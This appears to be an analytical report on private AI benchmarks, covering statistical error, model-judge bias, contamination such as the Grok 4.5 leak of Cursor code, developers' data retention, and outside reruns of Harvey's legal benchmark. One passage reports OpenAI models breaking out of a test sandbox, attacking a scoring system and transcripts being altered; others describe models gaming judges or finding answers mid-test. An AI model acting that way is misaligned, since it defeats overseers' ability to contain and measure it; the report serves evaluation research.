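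An offline test of AI code review tools can predict one aspect of users' experience and miss another. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 tools by whether programmers acted on their comments in live projects, and again by an offline test of 50 code changes with issues chosen by experts. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 for precision, which is the share of a tool's comments that were useful, but they did not agree on a measure that also counts missed issues. Programmers ignore some valid issues because they have other priorities, and experts list issues that programmers don't care about.

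The relationship between benchmark scores and users' ratings can also change from one pair of models to the next. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared changes in users' ratings with changes in scores on seven coding benchmarks. The correlation was 0.66 for the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, and −0.11 for the step from Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5. It is sensible to use offline tests to reject bad configurations and live tests to choose among the rest, as an evaluator at the software company JetBrains describes in *Worth Accepting*.

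### Whether private tests rank models differently

In October 2025 Harvey pointed out that professional benchmarks disagreed about which model was best. Pereyra (2025), in *A Framework for Domain-Specific Evaluations*, compared three of them. Mercor's put GPT-5 first, OpenAI's put Claude Opus 4.1 first, and Harvey's own BigLaw Bench gave GPT-5 a small lead. The top scores were 70%, 47% and 89%. Pereyra called these results "somewhere between meaningless and paradoxical" at face value, and conceded that none of the three could tell a busy junior lawyer which model to use. (He suggested Harvey.)

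Different scoring methods can explain the gap between 47% and 89%. Harvey's figure is the share of marks earned on a rubric, and a test that counts only finished tasks, or only wins against a human professional, will produce lower scores for the same work. The disagreement over first place is harder to interpret because the tests differ in their tasks, graders and harnesses all at once.

Several recent studies separate these causes a little better. Public and private scores agreed most closely on tests whose makers wrote both sets in the same way. *GIM* (2026), a test of reasoning across several fields, found a correlation of about 0.97 between scores on the two sets across 47 model configurations. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test of recruitment tasks, found rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00, though for only five models.

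CursorBench ranks models in a similar order to public coding tests, even though its tasks are different and kept secret. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores for ten models on CursorBench and two public tests. Calculated from these scores, the rank correlation with CursorBench is 0.87 for SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.88 for Terminal-Bench. Most of that agreement comes from the wide gap between strong and weak models. The order changes near the top, where Composer 2 is second on CursorBench but fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual, only 3.1 points behind first place. Some scores also come from different harnesses, which could have weakened the agreement.

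Agreement between public and private scores breaks down when people optimize for the public test or when the private data are of a different kind. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports on a contest for agents that handle industrial equipment. Teams could improve their entries against a public leaderboard before the organizers scored them on hidden tasks. The correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution, though with 13 entries the execution figure is indistinguishable from zero. *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings on public tables did not carry over to companies' tables. The programs it tested make predictions from tables and are not language models, so the finding is only an analogy here.

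Secrecy alone seems to change the ranking of models little when nobody has trained on the public tasks. A company's own benchmark is more likely to add information when the company's work is unusual or when it is choosing among a few leading models. The differences between leading models are small, however, so chance becomes a serious problem when comparing them.

### Chance error and the number of tasks

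If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error, meaning the typical size of the chance error in that score, is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

Harvey's private set has 120 tasks. A model that completes 12 of them scores 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 120) = 0.027, or about 2.7 points. A 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the model's long-run score on similar tasks could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. A rival model's two-point lead could easily be due to chance. At a score of 50%, the standard error is larger, about 4.6 points.

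The formula assumes the tasks are unrelated. Tasks from the same project or client file tend to be hard for the same reasons, so FrontierCode's 150 tasks from 36 projects probably contain less information than 150 unrelated ones. The formula also leaves out any error in the grading or the choice of work.

Some publishers give a score's margin of error. When Fable 5 came out, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that it scored 65.5% on a software test, plus or minus 6.2 points. The next four models scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, with margins of about 6.3 points. Fable 5's lead is clearly real, but the other four scores are so close that ranking them is little better than guessing. Cursor warns on its results page that small differences may mean nothing, but it doesn't publish the number of tasks, so readers can't work out what counts as small.

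A company can get more from the same number of tasks by comparing models task by task. If two models face different tasks, one may simply get an easier set. On the same tasks, difficulty affects both, and only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If b is the share that only the first model passes and c the share that only the second passes, the difference in scores is b − c and its standard error is

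√((b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n).

Suppose one model passes 66 of 120 tasks and another passes 60, a difference of five percentage points. If the models were tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of that difference would be 6.4 points. It falls to 3.5 points if they share the same tasks and 12 are passed only by the first model and 6 only by the second. The five-point lead still isn't convincing, because a fair coin tossed 18 times will split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6 about a quarter of the time.

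This problem remains when scores are very low. If a new model completes the same 12 legal tasks as the old one and two more, the only evidence that it is better is those two tasks. If two equally good models differed on two tasks, both differences would favor the same model half the time. Amp's result of 54 passes against 53 is even weaker evidence.

The table shows roughly how many tasks a company needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two models at the conventional 5% significance level. It assumes that both models score near 50% and, in the last column, that they disagree on 15% of tasks.

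| True difference | Separate tasks, per model | Same tasks for both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 110 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 460 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 2,900 |

Most of the customer benchmarks with published sizes have between 100 and 150 tasks. That is enough to detect a ten-point improvement if the company compares the models task by task, but too few to detect a two-point difference. When models score that close together, a company would do better to compare their prices.

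Models also give different answers when they attempt the same task again. If a company runs each task k times, the squared standard error becomes

(variance between tasks + variance between runs ÷ k) ÷ n.

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the variance between runs, not the variance between tasks. It helps most when the model has about an even chance of passing most tasks, and doesn't help at all if the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others. Repeated runs matter more when two models are compared on the same tasks, because much of the variance between tasks then cancels out, and variance between runs makes up more of what is left. Cursor averages several passes through CursorBench for this reason.

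*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) shows how little a single run of one task can reveal. Only 22 of the 113 tasks in a public coding test had single-run results that consistently tracked performance on the whole test. Conn then used a selected set of tasks to revise a coding agent's instructions. The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, a gain that chance could easily explain (p = 0.33), but the 58% fall in cost was much harder to explain by chance (p = 0.008). Companies' own tests may also measure cost much more precisely than quality.

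Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates adds another error, because the top score is usually partly due to luck. Gong and colleagues tested successive versions of a model on 19 essential cases during training, and the versions passed between 14 and 19 of them. They shipped versions with the highest scores in their runs. The chosen versions would probably score slightly lower on new cases.

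### Errors of model judges

All of these calculations treat the grades as correct, but some grades will be wrong when a model judge assigns them. Zhang and colleagues had experts repeat 125 of their judge's decisions on whether a programmer had acted on a review comment. The experts agreed with the judge on 85.6%.

Errors at that rate do more than add noise. If a judge wrongly fails a share f of good answers and wrongly passes a share g of bad ones, a model with true score p will appear to score

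p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

Suppose grading wrongly passes 14.4% of failed tasks and wrongly fails 14.4% of completed ones, in line with the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. A model that truly completes 10% of its tasks then appears to complete 21.5%, and one that completes 12% appears to complete 22.9%. Both scores are far too high, and the two-point difference has shrunk to 1.4 points. Adding tasks won't fix this, because the average error doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

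Long rubrics can push scores the other way. Suppose a judge has a 1% chance of error on each of the 60 or so criteria in one of Harvey's legal tasks, and the errors are independent. Flawless work would then have a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of passing all 60, as Harvey requires, even though the judge would mark 99% of the criteria as met on average. All-or-nothing scoring therefore needs a much more accurate judge than adding up marks does.

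A judge can also be accurate on average and still favor some models. It may prefer answers from its own family, perhaps because they share its style or make mistakes that it would make too. A company can check for this by having judges from different developers grade the same answers. Zhang and colleagues tried three families of judge on 180 code changes and found high agreement between them (0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But judges have little room for taste when matching a comment to a later code change and much more when grading a legal memo, so this result can't rule out favoritism in grading memos.

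Training can create a similar problem, because a model rewarded by a judge might learn to produce answers that the judge scores highly. Gong and colleagues used the same type of judge to reward their Copilot model during training and to grade it on some of the offline tests. They acknowledge that part of the improvement could reflect the judge's abilities, and that one set of test results may not be independent of the judge's development. Their live experiments are a useful check because users' behavior doesn't depend on the judge.

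An imperfect model judge can still be useful. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a judge from outside the system scored proposed business strategies, and its overall scores correlated at 0.67 with the results of live experiments. That is good enough to discard weak proposals, but the judge could easily rank two close ones in the wrong order.

A company choosing between two developers' models needs to know whether the gap between their scores depends on the judge. Suppose developer A's judge puts A's model five points ahead, and developer B's judge puts B's model one point ahead. Changing the judge then shifts the gap by six points, which is more than either lead. The company wouldn't know which judge to believe, so it would need people to grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

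## How private test material reaches the models

In July 2026 secrecy failed to protect CursorBench from contamination, and the developer involved was working with Cursor itself.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 8 July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, a model for coding and office work that it had trained alongside Cursor. The launch chart in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* covered three public coding tests and left out CursorBench. A footnote explained that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor wrote that the "exact impact is unclear", that it had removed the data for future models, and that it was working on a larger update to the benchmark.

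Cursor did publish the score on its results page, which in late July listed Grok 4.5 at 66.7%, with an asterisk and the same explanation. Grok 4.5 was level with Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, but cost $1.51 per task instead of $3.91. Cursor also includes CursorBench among the results on its product page for Grok 4.5.

Test material could reach the model without anyone copying the benchmark, because the answers to its tasks come from Cursor's own code. If the snapshot was newer than a task's fix, it contained the fix. An older snapshot would still have taught the model where things are in the codebase and what the internal names mean, which helps a lot when a request consists only of a stack trace and the word "fix".

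An outside developer would not normally have Cursor's private code. But the two companies pooled their material for joint training, including trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read) of Cursor's data on how people and agents work with code. They needed to keep Cursor's own repository out of this data, but the safeguard was either missing or faulty. The risk will probably last, since SpaceX has bought Cursor in a deal that tbreak reports closed on 14 August. Cursor deserves credit for disclosing the leak, which outsiders would have struggled to find.

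### Five types of contamination

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort contamination into five types by which defences fail to stop it. They conclude that a private held-out set stops only the first type. The table applies their scheme to a test built from bug fixes.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task or its answer, even reworded | The benchmark's files end up in training data | Keep the test private |
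| Derivative | The material behind the task | The company's codebase ends up in training data | Control where the source material goes |
| Temporal | An outcome that became known after the task was written | Someone publishes an explanation of the bug before the model's training ends | Use events later than the training data |
| Distributional | The general pattern of the tasks | A developer trains on thousands of similar bugs | Change names, numbers and details, and compare scores |
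| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The agent finds the fix in the project's history or online | Isolate the test and read the transcripts |

Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if holding the benchmark out would have prevented the exposure, and derivative if it would not have. Cursor did hold its benchmark out, so the Grok 4.5 leak was derivative.

The claim that privacy stops only one of the five types follows from the definitions, not from an experiment, and it is too pessimistic for some customer benchmarks. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test written from published case reports, which models may have been trained on before anyone wrote the test. Harvey's BigLaw Bench has a similar weakness because its documents are public. But a company that builds tasks from internal code keeps the source material private too, which also blocks the derivative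 route until the code gets out. Secrecy protects much less against the last two types.

Angulo and colleagues also tested whether two coders who had not helped design the scheme could apply it to 41 documents: 12 system cards (the reports developers publish with new models), 20 benchmark papers and nine third-party evaluations. For the first capability score in each document, the coders recorded whether each of eight items, including protection against each type of contamination, was fully reported, partly reported or omitted.

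The coders often disagreed. Their agreement on the eight items, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder coded five documents twice, and the two rounds agreed at 0.84. Some of the low scores are misleading. On derivative contamination, the coders gave the same answer for 79% of the documents but scored 0.00, because almost every answer was "absent" and they would have agreed about as often by chance. The coders did disagree about acquired contamination, giving the same answer only 55% of the time. Most of the disputes that remained after a clarification were about whether this type applied at all.

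The scheme is therefore a useful checklist, but two evaluators may well fill it in differently. The study's other finding is more secure. Of the 38 documents that remained after exclusions, none addressed all five types of contamination, and only 21% mentioned direct contamination, the best-known type. Readers of a published score usually can't tell which types the evaluator prevented.

### User sessions, uploaded code and people

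Cursor's data for Grok 4.5 included a wide range of users' interactions with their code. Such data could expose other companies' benchmarks too. Suppose a bank builds a test from its programmers' sessions with a coding assistant, and the assistant's maker sells or shares those sessions for training. A model could learn the request, the failed attempts and the final fix, even though the benchmark itself never left the bank's systems. Cursor did not say in its launch post whose sessions it had used. A company planning such a benchmark should check what its tools' makers may do with the sessions before it starts collecting them.

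Some tools also send more data than they need to. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Grok's command-line tool sent users' entire codebases to cloud storage, whereas other agents send only the code they read. The evidence proved that the files were sent and stored, not that anyone trained on them. But a company that kept its benchmark in the same project would have uploaded the hidden tests and reference answers too.

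People can also carry test material out. A maintainer who writes tasks for FrontierCode, or a lawyer who writes them for Harvey, could write training tasks for a model developer the next month. A contract can forbid copying, but the lawyer would still remember which nine problems make a good test of a merger file, and even an honest contributor might write something similar.

### What developers keep when a company runs a test

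To test a model through a developer's service, a company has to send the developer the tasks. If the model works as an agent, the developer also receives the parts of each file the model reads. The company can keep its reference answers private unless it uses a model judge. The judge needs the rubric, so a company that has Claude grade every answer through Anthropic's service sends Anthropic the criteria for every task.

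Running a held-out set on many models increases its exposure. Version 4.0 of Cursor's results page listed 81 configurations of models from eight developers, including Cursor. A company can run models with downloadable weights on its own machines, but the providers of the other models receive the prompts, usually several times, and the set stays private only if all of them handle it carefully.

Developers' terms treat storing a prompt separately from training on it. Under its standard terms for business users of its API, Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy, separate agreements and services that store data for longer. Some customers have zero data retention, which Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines as storing nothing after the response is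 returned, except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse.

Anthropic tightened these terms when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. To use the model, customers with zero retention had to accept storage for at least 30 days, even if they used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says it needs the stored data to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on this data and to log all human access to it. Anthropic can keep material it flags for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

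The rule still applied by default to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use these models with zero retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic plans to replace it with a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

In September, OpenAI instead promised approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models and said its staff could not see their conversations, except where federal law requires it. It also announced a system that would scan for misuse and report only the type of activity. At that point, neither company had explained how its software would read data that its staff could not see, and neither had published an independent audit.

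On the day Fable 5 was released, Harvey warned its customers that Anthropic would keep inputs, outputs and documents, generally for 30 days, and might review them for safety reasons (Harvey, 2026). Reviewers would see the material in a viewer that blocks exporting, copying and downloading. All processing would take place in the United States. Because these terms differed from the commitments in its existing contracts, Harvey left the model off unless a customer asked for it. Harvey had already run BigLaw Bench on Fable 5, so Anthropic's systems had handled those tasks under whatever terms covered Harvey's early access.

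*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize, a foundation that tests abstract reasoning with puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would not expose its private tasks to the retention rule. ARC Prize demands zero retention from every provider it tests, but acknowledges that sending tasks to outside services still leaves some exposure. It therefore keeps some tasks off outside services altogether. ARC-AGI-3, its test built from unfamiliar grid games, has 55 "semi-private" environments and 55 fully private ones, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*. A company could divide its own benchmark in the same way, but it could use the fully private part only on models it runs itself.

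When a developer stores test data for 30 days and promises not to train on it, the risk to most companies is probably small. The developer would gain little from breaking that promise for a hundred tasks, and it could lose a lot of business. Accidents are more likely than deliberate copying, and the Grok 4.5 leak was an accident.

### Training on similar tasks

A developer can also improve its score without seeing the test material, by training on similar tasks. To train Grok 4.5, engineers specified problems and how to check the solutions, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the training exercises. An exercise that pairs a vague bug report with an automatic check closely resembles a CursorBench task, even if the code is completely different.

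Researchers who want to measure general reasoning have more reason to worry about this than a buyer does. If a model has practised on thousands of bugs like the company's own, it will probably be better at fixing the company's next bug too, in which case the higher score is accurate. The score misleads the buyer when the practice helps with the test but not with the work. For example, a model might learn to mention every issue a legal rubric could list, which would make its memos longer without making them more useful.

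Claude Opus 5 shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. The model improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3. When Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and its score of 43.4 was about the same as those of Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of ARC-AGI-3's researchers, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning, which is fair because a few games can't separate the two explanations.

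Angulo and colleagues recommend a test that needs no access to the training data. Before scoring, the evaluator chooses changes to the tasks that should not affect their difficulty, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra sentence. If the model does much worse on the altered tasks, it may have relied on a familiar pattern. A company can do this cheaply with its own tasks, though a drop of a few points on a hundred tasks could easily be due to chance.

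### Answers found during the test

An agent may also find the answer while it works by searching the web or looking through the project's saved history, where the real fix is stored (a risk in Meta's REAP pipeline too).

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, checked how easily someone could find answers to a public test online. They ran 40 searches about 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 35 returned a page related to the task in the first ten results. Seven searches led directly to the answer and 23 to part of it. Agents could therefore have found answers this way, though the searches don't show that any did. Private tasks should not turn up in a search, but their solutions might. For example, one CursorBench bug came from esbuild, a public tool, and anyone could publish an explanation of it. The company could turn off web access during the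 test, but this would make the test less realistic, since its users' agents may have access.

The harness can also leak answers. Yang and colleagues audited nine configurations on a public leaderboard for agents and confirmed that in four of them, test information had entered the prompts, examples or other parts of the evaluation software. This may be the easiest route for a company that writes its own harness to overlook, because it doesn't require an outsider to do anything wrong.

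Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI models on a hacking test broke out of their restricted environment and into another company's systems. The evaluators had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the models had been attacking the scoring system. Angulo and colleagues point out that someone or something had also altered the transcripts, so reading them would not have been enough. One incident is too few to estimate how often this happens, and an ordinary bug-fixing test gives a model much less reason to try to break out.

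Reading transcripts is still worthwhile in ordinary cases. According to Anthropic's customer story, Cursor's engineers suspected Fable 5 of cheating when it set a new high on CursorBench. They read its reasoning on the hardest tasks and concluded that it had solved problems no earlier model could. Their review is reasonable evidence that Fable 5 did not look up the answers during the test, but weaker evidence that it had never seen the code, because a model that has partly memorized a fix can still write a convincing derivation of it.

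### How well detection works

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen test material is to ask the model to reproduce it, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. If the model recites the official fix word for word, it has seen it. If it doesn't, the evaluator has learned little, because training can improve a model's answers without enabling it to recite them. Text searches are also limited, because they miss reworded material. Angulo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level, and the usual overlap filters could not detect the reworded questions.

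Yang and colleagues paired each SWE-bench Verified task with a bug fix from outside the benchmark that came from the same project and was similar in date and size. They then asked two models to name the files each fix had changed, given only the project's name and the bug report. A model that had memorized the benchmark should do better on the benchmark tasks than on the matched ones.

On 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 was right 71% of the time on the benchmark tasks and 61% on the others. The 95% range for this ten-point gap was −3 to +23 points, so it could have been chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a seven-point gap with a similarly wide range. With the same amount of noise, an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap would have required about 350 pairs, far more tasks than most customer benchmarks contain. Even a clear gap would not have proved contamination, because OpenAI had selected the SWE-bench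 tasks for their clear descriptions.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues asked the models to reproduce key lines of the fix. The automatic scorer was unreliable. It reported two matches for DeepSeek on the benchmark's real answers, but human reviewers found that both were false alarms. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about whether the models had memorized the fixes.

Outsiders can sometimes prove that a model was trained on a test, but they have no good way to rule this out. A company could improve its chances of finding out by keeping a matched test that it never sends out, and it could avoid some of the exposure by using secure hardware. The developer is in a much better position to check, because it can search its own training data for the company's code.

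### What new tasks can and cannot fix

*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* reports that Cursor renews its tasks every two to three months. Tasks newer than a model's training data are initially free of direct and derivative contamination. They lose this protection with the next model if the company's code or sessions continue to reach the developer. If the new tasks are of a familiar kind, a model can still benefit from practice on similar ones, and an agent can still look up the answers during the test.

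In principle, replacing tasks also helps detect leaks, because a model that had seen the old tasks should lose more points than its rivals. The later Grok results show that this is hard in practice. Grok 4.6 came out in August and scored 70.8% on version 3.2 of CursorBench, just ahead of Fable 5's 70.5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). Cursor had said that future models would not be trained on the leaked code. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* says that Grok 4.5 generated some of the new model's training examples. Those examples might have passed on a little of what Grok 4.5 had learned.

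When Cursor moved to version 4.0, Grok 4.6 fell 29.4 points to 41.4%. The 26 other configurations on both of Cursor's results pages lost between 21.0 and 28.9 points, about 25 on average. Grok 4.6 lost the most, but only half a point more than GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort. Version 4.1, on Cursor's page at the start of December, changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. Grok 4.6 rose to 44.3% on this version, while GPT-5.6 Sol's best score fell from 41.7% to 40.9%.

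These figures are equally consistent with Grok 4.6 having a small leftover advantage on the old tasks and with it being weaker at the longer problems Cursor added in version 4.0. Grok 4.5, the model Cursor knows had seen the code, appears on neither of the newer pages. Cursor could have roughly estimated how much the leak raised Grok 4.5's score by running it on old and new tasks alongside models that had not seen the code.

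## What happened when others ran Harvey's private legal test

In June 2026 Harvey reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 10.4% of the private tasks in its Legal Agent Benchmark. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a score of 7.5% for the same model on Harvey's private set of 120 tasks. Harvey had let two outside evaluators, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, run the held-out set, accepting the extra exposure that comes with sharing it. Few owners of customer benchmarks have let outsiders check their private scores this way.

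An outsider can rerun a test with the owner's tasks, harness and judges. If the score changes, the cause is either chance or a difference that nobody wrote down. Vals AI came closest to this kind of rerun. An outsider can also reimplement the test, as Artificial Analysis did, by keeping the tasks and replacing the software or the judges. This shows how much the score depends on those choices. A third option is to try to replicate the finding on new tasks, to learn whether it holds beyond the original 120. Anthropic and the data company Mercor ran other tasks.

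### Who ran which tasks

Anthropic's system cards contain scores on two sets of tasks. Anthropic ran the public tasks itself, after excluding 16 of the 1,251 because their data were defective. Harvey ran the private tasks, and Anthropic quoted the results. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports 23.58% on the public tasks and 11.7% on the private ones. Harvey (2026) announced the same 11.7% in July. Both 11.7% figures come from Harvey's testing, so they don't independently confirm each other.

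*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) gave Harvey's first scores on its private tasks in May, and Harvey (2026) added a score for Claude Sonnet 5 at the end of June. The table compares the share of tasks completed under each evaluator. Mercor lists Legal Agent Benchmark among its open-source benchmarks, so Mercor presumably used the public tasks.

| Model | Harvey, private | Artificial Analysis v1.0, private | Anthropic, public | Mercor, public |
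|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.3% | 14.2% | 16.9% (Mythos 5) | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.7% | – | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.4% | 7.5% | – | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | – | – | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.4% | – | 8.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1% | – | – | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.8% | – | – | 0.7% |

In the first row, Anthropic tested Mythos 5, a sister model that Anthropic sometimes scores jointly with Fable 5.

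### What each evaluator changed

Harvey's harness gives a model six tools for reading, writing and editing files, finding files by name, searching text, and running commands. It also supplies three "skills", which are instructions and scripts for working with Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Artificial Analysis replaced all of this with its own harness, Stirrup, and a simple tool for running code, so a model has to produce a Word memo without those skills. Anthropic cut the tools down to a command line and a Python tool.

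The missing tools probably matter little. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses Harvey's full set, found that 93% of tool calls were for running commands and reading files. Text search accounted for 0.3%, because it works badly on Word and Excel files. The missing document scripts could matter more, because some of Harvey's criteria concern formatting.

Artificial Analysis is also stricter about file names. If a task asks for a report called "coc-analysis-report.docx", Harvey's software accepts a near match. Artificial Analysis requires the exact name, so a perfect memo saved as "final-report.docx" would fail. A lawyer could rename the file in seconds, but the wrong name would be a real failure in a system that passes files along automatically.

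Another difference probably raises the scores. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long folder of contracts can exceed that limit. In Harvey's original harness, a model that reached the limit failed the task. Stirrup condenses the earlier part of the work so the model can continue.

The runs differ most in which models act as judges. Harvey's method uses two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averages the share of tasks in which each finds that every criterion is met. A task that only one judge passes counts as half a task, which is why Harvey's 10.4% for Opus 4.8 corresponds to 12.5 tasks out of 120. In its first version, Artificial Analysis used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, after checking it against a panel of leading models. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, so a Claude model graded other Claude models.

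Small differences between judges have large effects on scores when every criterion has to pass. With about 60 criteria per task, a judge that wrongly failed an extra 1% of criteria at random would reduce a score of 13% to about 7%.

### Which differences exceed chance

Harvey's and Artificial Analysis's results are close when measured by the number of tasks completed. Fable 5 completed 16 tasks for Harvey and 17 for Artificial Analysis, and Sonnet 5 completed seven and six, respectively. Only Opus 4.8's results differ noticeably, with 12.5 tasks completed for Harvey and nine for Artificial Analysis.

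The standard error of Harvey's score for Fable 5 is 3.1 points, but that includes chance variation in which tasks are in the set. Both evaluators used Harvey's private set, so chance variation between runs is more relevant here. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version still runs each task only once. Anthropic ran the public tasks five times and gives a margin of 0.36 points for Sonnet 5 and 0.4 for Mythos 5. With 120 tasks run once instead of 1,235 run five times, the same variability would typically move a score by one to three points, depending on whether Anthropic's margin describes single runs or their average.

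Chance could therefore explain the 2.9-point gap for Opus 4.8. Even if Artificial Analysis passed no task that Harvey failed, their results would differ on only three or four tasks. Four differences that were each equally likely to go either way would all go the same way one time in eight.

The reimplementation's scores match the original's about as well as 120 tasks can show, but this is a weak test. Nobody could tell from these scores whether Artificial Analysis's method is two points harsher, or whether its strict file-name requirements and more lenient treatment of long tasks cancel out.

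Some comparisons between models are firmer. Fable 5 leads Sonnet 5 by 7.5 points in Harvey's results and 9.2 points in Artificial Analysis's, and each lead is about two standard errors or more. Artificial Analysis also described Fable 5's score as almost double Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 passed 17 tasks and Opus 4.8 passed nine, and how convincing that lead is depends on how many of the tasks Opus 4.8 passed were ones Fable 5 failed.

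Harvey called Opus 5's score of 11.7% "a meaningful step up" from earlier Opus models. That score amounts to 14 completed tasks, against 12.5 for Opus 4.8. Mercor found a much wider gap, with Opus 5 at 17.8% and Opus 4.8 at 9.4%, apparently on a far larger set of tasks. Harvey was therefore probably right about Opus 5, but its own scores were not enough to show it.

A weaker claim in the May results is that the best legal agents would combine several models. Grupen and colleagues concluded this after dividing the practice areas into three groups of equal size and finding a different leader in each. GPT-5.5 led one group, but its overall score of 2.1% is equivalent to 2.5 tasks out of 120, so it can't have led by more than two or three tasks. The advice to combine models may still be good, but a different set of tasks could easily have produced different leaders.

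### Faults in the tasks and the grading

While running the benchmark, Vals AI found that the judges weren't receiving tracked changes. Lawyers negotiate by marking up each other's drafts, and Word records every insertion and deletion for the other side to review. Harvey's software lost these marks when it read a submitted file, so the judges graded markups without a record of what the model had inserted or deleted. Vals AI wrote a fix and contributed it to Harvey's public code.

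Anthropic made the same repair in its own version of the test and recovered work cut off at the length limit. It estimates that the two changes together raise any model's score by 0.5 to 1 point. That is small next to Opus 5's 23.58%, but it would have been a large part of GPT-5.5's 2.1%.

The private tasks also had faults. Version 1.1 of the Vals test uses a corrected set, for which Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy and replaced one mismatched source document. Vals AI doesn't say who found these faults.

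If the private tasks have about 60 criteria each, like the public ones, the set has roughly 7,200 criteria, and the 17 impossible ones are only about 0.2% of them. But one impossible criterion fails a whole task. At best, all 17 were in the same task, but at worst they were in 17 different tasks, which would make 14% of the set impossible and prevent any model from scoring above 86%.

Even the worst case would have made little difference to the scores of the time. Fable 5's 16 completed tasks would have been out of a possible 103, giving it 15.5% instead of 13.3%. The ranking would hardly have changed, because every model would have been affected. The worst case matters more for claims about how much models still have to improve. Artificial Analysis wrote in July that the best model still left about 86% of the legal work incomplete, and up to 14 percentage points of that might have been work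 that nobody could have completed under the rubric.

The new Vals version also fixes several harness problems that could fail a model for reasons unrelated to law. If a model saves its work using the harness's shorthand for the output folder, the file now reaches the judges. If a model stops without declaring that it has finished, the harness now prompts it to continue instead of ending the run. Like Artificial Analysis, Vals AI now condenses long tasks instead of failing them.

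### Meeting 96% of the criteria and completing 27% of the tasks

Gemini 4 Argon leads the corrected Vals test. It meets 96.3% of the criteria but completes only 27.1% of the tasks. The gap looks strange until one multiplies the chances. If a task has 60 criteria and the model has an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting them all is

0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10.

The model completes more than two and a half times as many tasks as this predicts, so its failures must cluster, with several mistakes in some tasks and none in others.

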